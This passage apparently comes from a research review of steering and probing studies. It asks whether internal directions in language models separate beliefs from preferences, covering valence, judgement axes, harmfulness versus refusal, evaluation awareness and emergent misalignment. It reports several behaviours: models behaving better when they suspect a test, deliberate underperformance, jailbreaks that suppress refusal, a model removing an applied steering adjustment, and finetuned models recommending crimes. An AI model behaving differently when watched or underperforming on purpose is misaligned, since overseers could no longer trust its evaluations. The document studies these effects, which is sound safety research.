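In Gemma, at the end of the supplied response, the preference vector scored the harmful tasks above the benign ones only under the evil persona. The text encoder always scored the benign tasks higher. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the evil persona narrowed the preference vector's gap between benign and harmful tasks without reversing it.

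The probe trained on the default assistant also partly worked on other personas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, even though the default assistant's own utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with them. Across seven personas, a probe trained on one always predicted another's preferences better than assuming that the two had the same preferences.

Results were mixed for personas created by finetuning. A probe trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B gave better predictions than that assumption for all eleven finetuned characters tested. But when Gilg and colleagues finetuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, probes transferred poorly between the original and sadistic versions, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. A probe trained before a preference edit may therefore fail to predict the model's preferences afterwards.

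### Changing choices with the vector

Gilg and colleagues next steered Gemma by adding the vector to its activations on the description of one task and subtracting it on the description of the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 0.01 at the most negative strength to 0.99 at the most positive. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, which suggests that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

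In Qwen, the largest swing in that probability at ordinary steering strengths was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better. Much stronger steering raised the swing to at most 0.17. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering one layer may not suit Qwen's architecture, which routes each token through only part of the network. Still, the result shows that a direction may be of little use for changing a preference even when researchers can read the preference from it accurately.

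Gilg and colleagues do not claim that the vector is unique. When they removed it from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on new ones. Removing the vector while Gemma was choosing changed only 1% to 2% of its choices, even at the layer where steering worked best, which was fewer than removing a random direction changed. Gemma evidently doesn't need this vector to make its choices, so erasing it would not erase the preferences.

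### The vector also responds to truth

Gilg and colleagues also applied the probe to 500 true and 500 false statements that both models could judge correctly. The probe was trained only on choices between tasks, but it scored true statements higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, a random true statement would score higher than a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

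The higher scores for true statements could reflect a preference for telling the truth. Each prompt either included an instruction to say the statement or presented it as the model's answer, and a helpful assistant would rather say something true. When the prompt described the model as a compulsive liar, Gemma's scores reversed, with false statements ahead by 1.84 standard deviations. A direction that represented only truth should not reverse if the model still distinguishes true statements from false ones. However, the text encoder separated true from false statements about as well, and its scores also reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the wording of the conversation.

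If the vector reflects a preference for honesty, even a perfect belief edit will change its readings. Suppose synthetic documents lead an honest assistant to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F. It will be more willing to say so, and the probe's score for that statement should rise. The higher score would not be a cross-effect, because the assistant's terminal preference for honesty hasn't changed.

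It would be a bigger problem if steering along the vector also changed what a model takes to be true. Gilg and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues in which a single axis controlled judgements of both value and truth in a smaller Qwen model. Their own experiments are another reason for concern. They wrote long prompts that each contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and harmless versions with a routine detail in its place. Without steering, Gemma never objected to the harmless versions. When the researchers steered negatively on the routine detail, Gemma raised an ethical concern 49% of the time. When they steered on a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt, the rate was 2%.

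The steering may have made Gemma believe that the detail was improper, or it may have made Gemma averse to the task and led it to invent a reason. Asking factual questions under the same steering, such as whether the email reveals anything confidential, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Emotions and hidden valence

Emotions often involve both beliefs and preferences. Someone who is afraid of a dog usually believes that it might bite and wants to get away from it. In a 2026 study at Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues used stories about different emotions to find directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that these directions predict the model's preferences and can change them. But steering towards fear might make an option less attractive by making it seem more dangerous, in which case the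 intervention would have changed the preference by changing a belief.

Berg and Kaiser studied valence, meaning how good or bad a state is. They built a valence vector by contrasting a model's activations on passages about states such as contentment and relief with its activations on passages about states such as distress and dread. Then, without steering the model, they had it describe two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each.

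Next, they had the model process the finished conversation again and added the vector only during the turns about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would continue in. The text was identical at every steering strength, so the only difference was in the model's cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. In one conversation, positive steering raised the odds that the model would choose the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1.

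In five of the seven open-weight models tested, positive steering made the model favour a zone and negative steering made the model avoid it. The effect was not robust in the other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Steering the five models along directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had smaller effects. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the result, so the vector wasn't just making the model more likely to name the steered zone.

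The researchers also checked whether steering had disturbed the models' memory by asking them to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word. Accuracy stayed about the same in five models but fell in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B as steering became stronger. The results from the five models are evidence that an intervention on valence can leave other information intact. However, a model could repeat a description of Zone K7 perfectly and still have come to believe that the zone is unpleasant.

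Berg and Kaiser tested saved versions of OLMo-2-32B to find out when in training the effect appears. It was almost absent after initial training and still small after finetuning on example answers. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence vector hardly changed between these stages, with a cosine similarity above 0.995, where 1 means the same direction. Preference training seems to have taught the model to act on a distinction it already represented. A probe that reads valence could therefore miss a preference edit that changes only how the model uses the valence vector.

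### A liking for the place, or a belief about it?

In these experiments, the conversation describes the model itself visiting the zones. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya made the visits, then steered the model during those passages. This changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested.

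When one conversation included visits by both the model and Maya, the model's own visits influenced its choice somewhat more than Maya's did, and Maya's visits had more influence on what it expected her to choose. The researchers also asked the model what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. Steering changed its predictions about Sam at least as much as it changed its own choice.

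Berg and Kaiser conclude that the induced state mainly becomes a value attached to the zone, which anyone choosing can pick up. This makes the intervention look more like a belief edit than a preference edit. The model may have preferred pleasant places all along, and the steering may have changed which place it took to be pleasant. Its preference for one zone would then be instrumental, and its terminal preferences could be unchanged.

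The model might instead have acquired a liking for the zone and assumed that Sam would share it. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the predictions about Sam may reflect a failure to keep track of what other people know. Researchers could test for a projected preference by telling the model that Sam enjoys frightening places. If negative steering had made the model believe that a zone was frightening, it should then expect Sam to choose that zone, but if it was only projecting a new dislike onto Sam, it should still expect Sam to avoid it. Researchers could also tell the model that both zones had been completely rebuilt. A belief about the old zone should then matter less, while a dislike attached to its name might persist.

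In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser told OLMo-2-32B that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without saying what it did, and gave the model a tool to remove the adjustment. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% at half strength, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% when they steered in random directions.

The model can't have removed the steering because of a belief about a zone, since it was not choosing between zones. It might have removed it out of aversion to the negative state. But the steering was on while the model wrote, so the model could have detected a change in its text and inferred that the steering was making its answers worse. That new belief, together with an existing preference for giving good answers, would be enough to explain the removal.

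## Does a network keep judgements of truth, judgements of value and decisions apart?

If a language model used one internal quantity to judge both what is true and what is good, editing that quantity would change both its beliefs and its preferences. The preference vector responds to true statements, which hints that such a quantity exists, and research on value judgements offers more direct evidence. But research on harmful requests suggests that models assess a request separately from deciding how to respond to it.

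### One axis for the true and the good

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and had it answer A for support or B for opposition. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most, which they call the judgement axis. At layer 28, this axis accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's answer.

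They built two other axes in the same way. For the valence axis, the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. For the truth axis, it classified statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" as right or wrong. They then compared each axis with the judgement axis, using both the positions of the words or statements along the two axes and the directions of the axes.

| Axis compared with the judgement axis | Correlation between positions on the two axes | Similarity of the axes themselves |
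|---|---|---|
| Valence of words | 0.964 | 0.556 |
| Truth of alphabetical statements | 0.995 | 0.640 |

Steering along the judgement axis changed which word the model chose from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's answers to factual questions and the reasons it gave for them. When steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it cited their biological classification when steered towards "yes" and listed the differences between them when steered towards "no". In all eight models tested, stronger steering towards a false answer produced more arguments that used false claims to support it.

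Lu and colleagues conclude that models represent "what is good" and "what is true" on a shared dimension, which they renamed the valence-assent axis.

### Valuing or assenting?

In every task used to build the axes, the model gave a verdict for or against something. The axes might therefore represent only whether the verdict would be favourable, which could produce the same correlations even if the model judged truth and value in entirely different ways.

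The effect of steering on a false statement and its opposite helps distinguish these explanations.

| What steering increases | Answer to "'ice' comes before 'house'" | Answer to "'house' comes before 'ice'" |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that "ice" comes first | More often "right" | More often "wrong" |
| Readiness to assent | More often "right" | More often "right" |

The results look more like assent. Lu and colleagues balanced true and false statements, and steering in the positive direction pushed the model towards "right" on both kinds, which no consistent belief about the alphabet would explain. In some responses the model's reasoning stayed factually correct but contradicted its final answer, so the steering had not erased the relevant knowledge.

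In several of the models, positions on the axis also predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the truth. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, positions in Gemma-2-9B scored 1.000 for predicting its answers about letters, but only 0.706 for predicting whether the statements were true. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, was an exception, with scores of 0.938 for its own answers and 0.999 for the truth. Its axis therefore carried information about truth that its answers did not fully reflect.

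The word-choice experiment is harder to explain as assent. The prompt was a string of Xs followed by two words to choose from, so there was no claim to accept or reject. Steering still shifted the choice towards the positive word. But some of the words, such as "correct", express assent, so separate results for words such as "gain" and "loss" would be more informative.

A model's answer to even a plain yes-or-no question can reflect several tendencies. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" to "do you approve?" and "no" to "do you oppose?". If it answers "yes" to both, it may favour the word "yes", the option listed first, or affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang calls this last tendency "verdict attachment" and isolated it by changing the order of the options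 and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a strong pull towards the word "no" (−0.70) and almost no verdict attachment (0.04). GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had almost no pull towards either word (−0.03), but a verdict attachment of 0.42. A test that only reversed the question would not have detected a problem with GPT-5.6-Luna. These tendencies vary between models, as *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found, and can vary within a single model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured the excess of "yes" answers across opposite phrasings and found that pressure in the prompt could lower it by up to 26.4 percentage points. Steering might also change this excess.

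Huang's method could therefore show what steering along the judgement axis changes. If steering makes a model approve of an action more, the model should say "yes" more often when asked whether it approves and less often when asked whether it opposes. If steering instead increases verdict attachment, the model should say "yes" more often to both questions. Lu and colleagues used A and B as answer labels in one task, M and N in another, and also number ratings, so a pull towards a particular word can't explain their results. But varying the labels did not separate a favourable opinion from an affirmative verdict.

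They also predict that the axis will have little effect on a question such as "3 + 8 = ?", which gives the model nothing to endorse. If steering left such answers unchanged but reversed the model's verdict on "3 + 8 = 11", it would change the model's assent without changing its belief. An edit along the axis could then alter what a model says about both truth and value without changing its credences or terminal preferences.

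### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. A model has read the full instruction by both points, but they had noticed that removing the formatting tokens made models refuse harmful requests much less often.

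The researchers first located two groups of activations, one from harmful requests that a model refused and one from harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which group the activations from the model's mistakes resembled.

| Mistake | At the end of the instruction, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a harmful request | Harmful requests | Accepted requests |
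| Refusing a harmless request | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt reflected what the model was about to do. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They compared it with a refusal direction, which contrasts refused and accepted requests. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model's judgement of harm or its decision to refuse changed.

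### The reply inversion task

To find out, they followed the request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges a request harmful normally refuses, but here it had to agree. Making the model judge the request more harmful should therefore make "Certainly" more likely, while pushing it towards refusal words should make "No" more likely.

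Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with requests to make a cake and a bomb.

| Request | Steering | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | "No" |
| Make a cake | Towards harmfulness | "Certainly" |
| Make a cake | Towards refusal | "No" |
| Make a bomb | None | "Certainly" |
| Make a bomb | Away from harmfulness | "No" |
| Make a bomb | Towards refusal | "No" |

There is strong evidence that steering along the harmfulness direction changes a model's judgement of the request. It makes the model refuse to help with a cake, but also makes it say "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm. A changed judgement explains both responses, whereas a push towards refusal words or towards assent would explain only one of them.

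The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change this judgement is weaker. The model would have answered "No" about the cake without steering. In the bomb example, steering towards refusal changes "Certainly" to "No", probably because it makes the word "No" more likely, not because it makes the model think a bomb is harmless. If so, the "No" about the cake could have the same cause, and would not show that the model still judged the cake harmless.

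A reader of the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised a related objection, that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. Asking the model to answer A or B, and varying which letter means "harmful", would avoid this problem. If steering towards refusal leaves the model's judgement unchanged, it should not consistently favour the letter that means "harmless".

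Evidence from training also supports the separation. When Zhao and colleagues finetuned models to accept harmful requests, the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, also suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

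Training can change this separation. *HARC* (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, and some of the jailbreaks it studied worked by suppressing the harmfulness direction rather than the refusal direction. It also introduces a finetuning method that couples the two directions to make the model harder to jailbreak. How well an editor can change one without the other may therefore depend on how developers trained the model.

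Even completely separating harmfulness from refusal would not separate beliefs from preferences. Judging that a request is harmful requires predicting what might happen and applying a standard for what counts as harm. A model might judge a guide to picking locks harmful because it expects readers to commit burglary, or because it gives great weight to even a small risk of burglary. Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness signal a belief, but their experiments separate an appraisal of the request from the decision about how to respond.

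Factual questions could help separate the beliefs behind a model's appraisal from the standard it applies, as with Gemma's ethical objections under steering. If a model steered to see a cake recipe as harmful says the recipe would produce a poisonous gas, the steering has changed a belief about chemistry. If it still describes the recipe accurately, the steering may have changed only the standard.

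### Steering what a model believes about being tested

Whether a conversation is a test is a matter of fact, so changing a model's view of it should be closer to a pure belief edit. The usual steering vector for this comes from work by Tim Hua and colleagues in 2025. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, rebuilt it from the same 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair contains text such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other contains text such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer, the vector is the average difference

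$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^{\text{user}})-a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\big)$$

where a(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x. Adding v steers the model towards treating the conversation as ordinary use, which researchers call deployment, and subtracting it steers the model towards treating it as a test.

Hua and colleagues tried the vector on a model they had trained to write type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional labels for the kinds of data in a Python program. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report that steering towards deployment reduced this behaviour. The contrast between a user and an evaluator has no obvious connection with type hints except through what the model had learned about tests, so the reduction is reasonable evidence that the vector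 changed something like a belief.

Donnelly and colleagues used an even more arbitrary signal, the sign §. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of models that put § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's explicit reasoning about tests. The researchers then told the model that it belonged to this family and measured how often it used §.

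| Condition | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | General knowledge test (MMLU) | Real users' conversations (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.0% | 99.7% | 14.8% |
| Vector, towards evaluation | 40.8% | 99.9% | 37.5% |
| Vector, towards deployment | 0.2% | 90.6% | 0.9% |
| Prompt says this is an evaluation | 94.3% | 99.9% | 62.1% |
| Prompt says this is not an evaluation | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

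A vector that only made the model more cautious should not make it write § more often. On the general knowledge test, however, steering towards deployment left § in 90.6% of answers, while telling the model that it was not being evaluated removed § almost completely. The vector evidently did not control everything that made the model treat a question as part of a test.

The same vector was also a poor probe. Its reading just before the model began to reason predicted whether the sign would appear no better than chance, with a median score of 0.485 across four sets of prompts. Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their vector distinguished test prompts from real conversations in all six models, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. But its reading on a prompt correlated at less than 0.19 with how clearly the model then said that it was being tested, and in four of the six models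 it did no better than a random direction. Steering Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models towards evaluation still made them say more clearly that they were being tested. A direction can therefore change a behaviour without being what normally determines it.

A model's statements about being tested are also an incomplete measure of what it believes. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning of models trained to use type hints more often in tests. One model still used type hints 65.3 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment.

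### Did the steering change a belief or a disposition?

Researchers mainly want to know whether a model's good conduct depends on believing it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes tests in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model less often mentioned being evaluated, and it misbehaved more. One would expect this if the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test. But suspicion could also make a model more careful in general, so suppressing it might change conduct without changing any belief about tests.

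*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering strongly affected how often the model QwQ showed awareness of being evaluated on harmful requests. The rate was 22.9% without steering, 0% with steering towards unawareness and 54.7% with steering towards awareness. Donnelly and colleagues note that the effects of such steering on safety-related behaviour differed in size and direction between models. In the self-preservation experiment on Nemotron, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* found words that signal awareness at a rate of only 0.8% before steering. Suppressing awareness hardly changed the results, possibly because there was so little to suppress.

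Comparisons with other vectors are essential because almost any large enough change to a model's activations will change its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites an experiment by Read and colleagues in which vectors unrelated to testing matched the effects of vectors designed to suppress a model's awareness of being tested.

*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* tested whether steering Llama-3.1-8B along an evaluation direction changed how much it underperformed when prompted to do so deliberately. It used 24 random directions as controls. At layer 24, steering changed accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, but random directions changed it by just as much. At layer 12, where the direction worked better for recognising unfamiliar descriptions of a test, the change was 1.77 points, also no larger than chance would explain. The steering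 was gentle, so stronger steering might have had an effect.

Even a vector that beats random controls may change more than one belief. Zhuang and Aranguri examined 55 harmful prompts that made Qwen3-32B especially likely to mention being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it did not mention a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety. Among responses that mentioned a test, steering towards awareness of being tested cut the share that referred only to safety from 43.9% to 19.4% and raised the share that referred only to abilities from 28.9% to 57.0%. Zhuang and Aranguri can't tell whether the steering changed how the model interpreted tests it would have noticed anyway or made it notice tests in different responses.

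None of these controls rules out that a vector changes behaviour directly as well as through a belief. A better control could use the logic of reply inversion, training one copy of a model to write § only when tested and another to write it only when not tested. If a vector makes both copies believe they are being tested, the first should write § more often and the second less often. If the vector directly encourages writing §, both should write it more often.

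### Why angles between directions settle little

When researchers find one direction for truth and another for value, they often measure the angle between them. Its cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A small angle does not necessarily mean that the network treats the two quantities as one, nor does a right angle necessarily mean that it keeps them apart.

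Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first recording whether a statement is true and the second whether it is good news. The direction for truth is (1, 0) and the direction for good news is (0, 1), at right angles. If a researcher tests only statements that are both true and good news, at (1, 1), or both false and bad news, at (−1, −1), positions along the two directions will have a correlation of 1. If the researcher adds true statements that are bad news, at (1, −1), and false ones that are good news, at (−1, 1), so that all four kinds are equally common, the correlation falls to 0 even though the network is the same.

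In general, the correlation between positions along directions u and w is

$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma w}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma u)(w^\top\Sigma w)}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary across the chosen examples. If they vary mostly along one line, any two directions that pick up that variation will look nearly interchangeable. This is how Lu and colleagues could find a correlation of 0.995 between positions on two axes whose own similarity was only 0.640, equivalent to an angle of about 50 degrees. Their alphabetical statements varied in truth but not noticeably in how welcome they were, and their single words had valence but were neither true nor false. Neither set could show what the model does when truth and value conflict.

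Even when two directions are perpendicular, one quantity can still influence the other. Adding a vector at one layer leaves the reading along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but later layers can compute one quantity from the other. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, yet steering towards harmfulness still made the model refuse, as one would expect if it refuses requests because it judges them harmful. A cosine of 0.1 is also well above what chance would produce, since two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016.

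Two vectors can point in similar directions and still differ in a way that affects behaviour. If both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8, the difference between them has length 0.63. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* found a cosine of about 0.8 between a vector for being graded by a human and one for being graded by a machine. The two may both partly represent being graded in general. But when the model was steered along the difference between them in simulated scenarios of murder and corporate espionage, it misbehaved more in the machine-grader direction and less in the human-grader direction.

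Different directions can also produce the same behaviour. In *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, two separately trained vectors had a cosine of only about 0.5, but both made Gemma 3 12B favour the same kind of choice between risky and safe options. A direction can also stay the same while its effects change, as happened with the valence vector in OLMo-2-32B. Heidari and colleagues' evaluation vector hardly changed across the later training stages of two Olmo models, with cosines of at least 0.998, but steering had a larger effect at each successive stage.

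## Do the beliefs and preferences belong to the model or to the character it plays?

A language model playing a ship's doctor in 1880 may recommend bloodletting, say there are 38 US states and express hope for a fair wind. Playing the role doesn't change its weights, and it can return to its usual answers in the next message. The doctor and the default assistant have different beliefs and preferences, although the same network produces both.

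Researchers call the character that a model portrays its persona. An edit that replaced one persona with another would change beliefs and preferences together, even if each character's own beliefs and preferences stayed the same. There is some evidence of this already, since the preference vector's readings changed when Gemma took on an evil persona.

### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires modelling the people in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The paper readily attributes beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but is more cautious about attributing them to the network.

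On this account, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. One version treats finetuning as roughly a Bayesian update. If a character c would give the answer y to the prompt x with probability P(y | x, c), then

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 0.01 to its being a malicious one. The careful programmer would leave a certain security hole in the code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. One training example with such a hole raises the probability of malice to 0.34, and a second raises it to 0.96. But if the prompt asks for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the example isn't evidence of malice. This would explain why stating in the prompt that bad conduct is acceptable can stop it from spreading. Marks and colleagues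 think the strictest version of this view, in which finetuning only updates these probabilities, is too strong for the evidence.

They also describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. They explain this as the model becoming more confident that the Assistant lives in the nineteenth century. This changes only one of the network's beliefs, about who is speaking, but it changes a whole set of the Assistant's beliefs and probably some of its preferences too.

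### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues describe several views of how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's psychology explains. The views differ on what else besides the Assistant might have goals, and so on what someone editing the model would miss by studying only the Assistant.

| View | What has goals | What studying the Assistant would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | No other goals |
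| Router | The characters, and a simple mechanism that chooses among them | A goal built into the choice, such as keeping users engaged |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who plays the Assistant | The actor's own beliefs and goals |
| Narrative | Perhaps the story in which the Assistant appears | Where the story is heading |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional alien creature | The network itself | Goals that may be unlike any human's |

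In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences seemed to affect text written in the user's voice. In the prompt, a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a task it likes, a question about dice, and tails meant one it dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its assistant training, the same network usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50% across 50 versions of the prompt. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may have carried over into the other voices the network produces. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows which explanation is right.

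They also give an example in which switching characters looks like a change in knowledge. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray an Alice who lies (a preference edit), or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know (a persona change). The training might also have erased Alice's memory of the Games (a belief edit). All three produce the same denial. Asking about the Olympics and an unrelated event from 2023 in one question would help detect a switch to Bob, since he would know about neither.

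### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues built steering vectors for characters' traits, such as evil, and called them persona vectors. According to Marks and colleagues, training data and prompts can both move a model along the same vectors, as one would expect if finetuning selects among characters the model already knows.

A persona vector may not separate beliefs from preferences. The "evil" vector breaks down into smaller features, including insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. Because an insult could express a wish to hurt someone and a conspiracy theory is a claim about the world, steering along the vector could change both what the character wants and what it believes.

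### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread from narrow training to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The persona account predicts this, because a well-meaning teacher would also write such code.

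Several groups have found features that fit this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

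Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful finetuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, with a prompt describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, and extracted a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

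This is strong evidence that the directions matter. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may block learning from bad examples in general. In Nadaf's runs, the security-course version of the code produced at least as much misalignment (4.5% to 8.0%) as the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%), which is unexpected under the persona account.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Finetuned models gave less evil answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For models prompted to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but it varied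 widely between models. It was −0.66 for the prompted Olmo model, about the same as for the finetuned Olmo model, and +0.69 for the prompted Gemma model.

Li and colleagues also found that "misalignment" can mean different things inside one model. They took a model finetuned on bad medical advice and removed the misalignment direction found in a copy finetuned on insecure code. The medical model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers an explanation for broad misalignment that doesn't involve characters. It proposes that a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable and efficient solution for training to find than a narrow one.

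Asking an edited model to describe itself is a poor way to find out whether its persona has changed. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) finetuned one model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though they also often gave harmful answers. The insecure-code version picked out its own harmful answers 14% of the time and its own harmless ones 97% of the time. One might expect more consistent self-descriptions if finetuning had installed a new character.

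Finetuning may also damage a model's general ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before finetuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised this to 48%, so some of the damage comes from finetuning itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that common misalignment scores depend heavily on who judges the answers and do not separate misconduct from a general loss of ability.

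Together, these studies suggest that representations of characters contribute to emergent misalignment, but that finetuning does not simply replace the Assistant with one coherent villainous character.

### Truth directions that follow the role

The readings of a truth probe can also change with the character the model plays. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. At first, telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed the probe's readings. They added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data so that it would track something more stable than the answer the model was about to give.

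They then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to have said strange things. In one, it came to describe itself as a god after discussing chakras, which some traditions hold to be centres of spiritual energy in the body. The probe still separated true from false on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

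In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Science fiction that the model had supposedly written on request changed the readings much less, so the content alone doesn't explain the swings. Lampinen and colleagues attribute them to role-play and doubt that the model's underlying beliefs changed. They tested only a few conversations and did not show that the direction they probed causes the model's answers.

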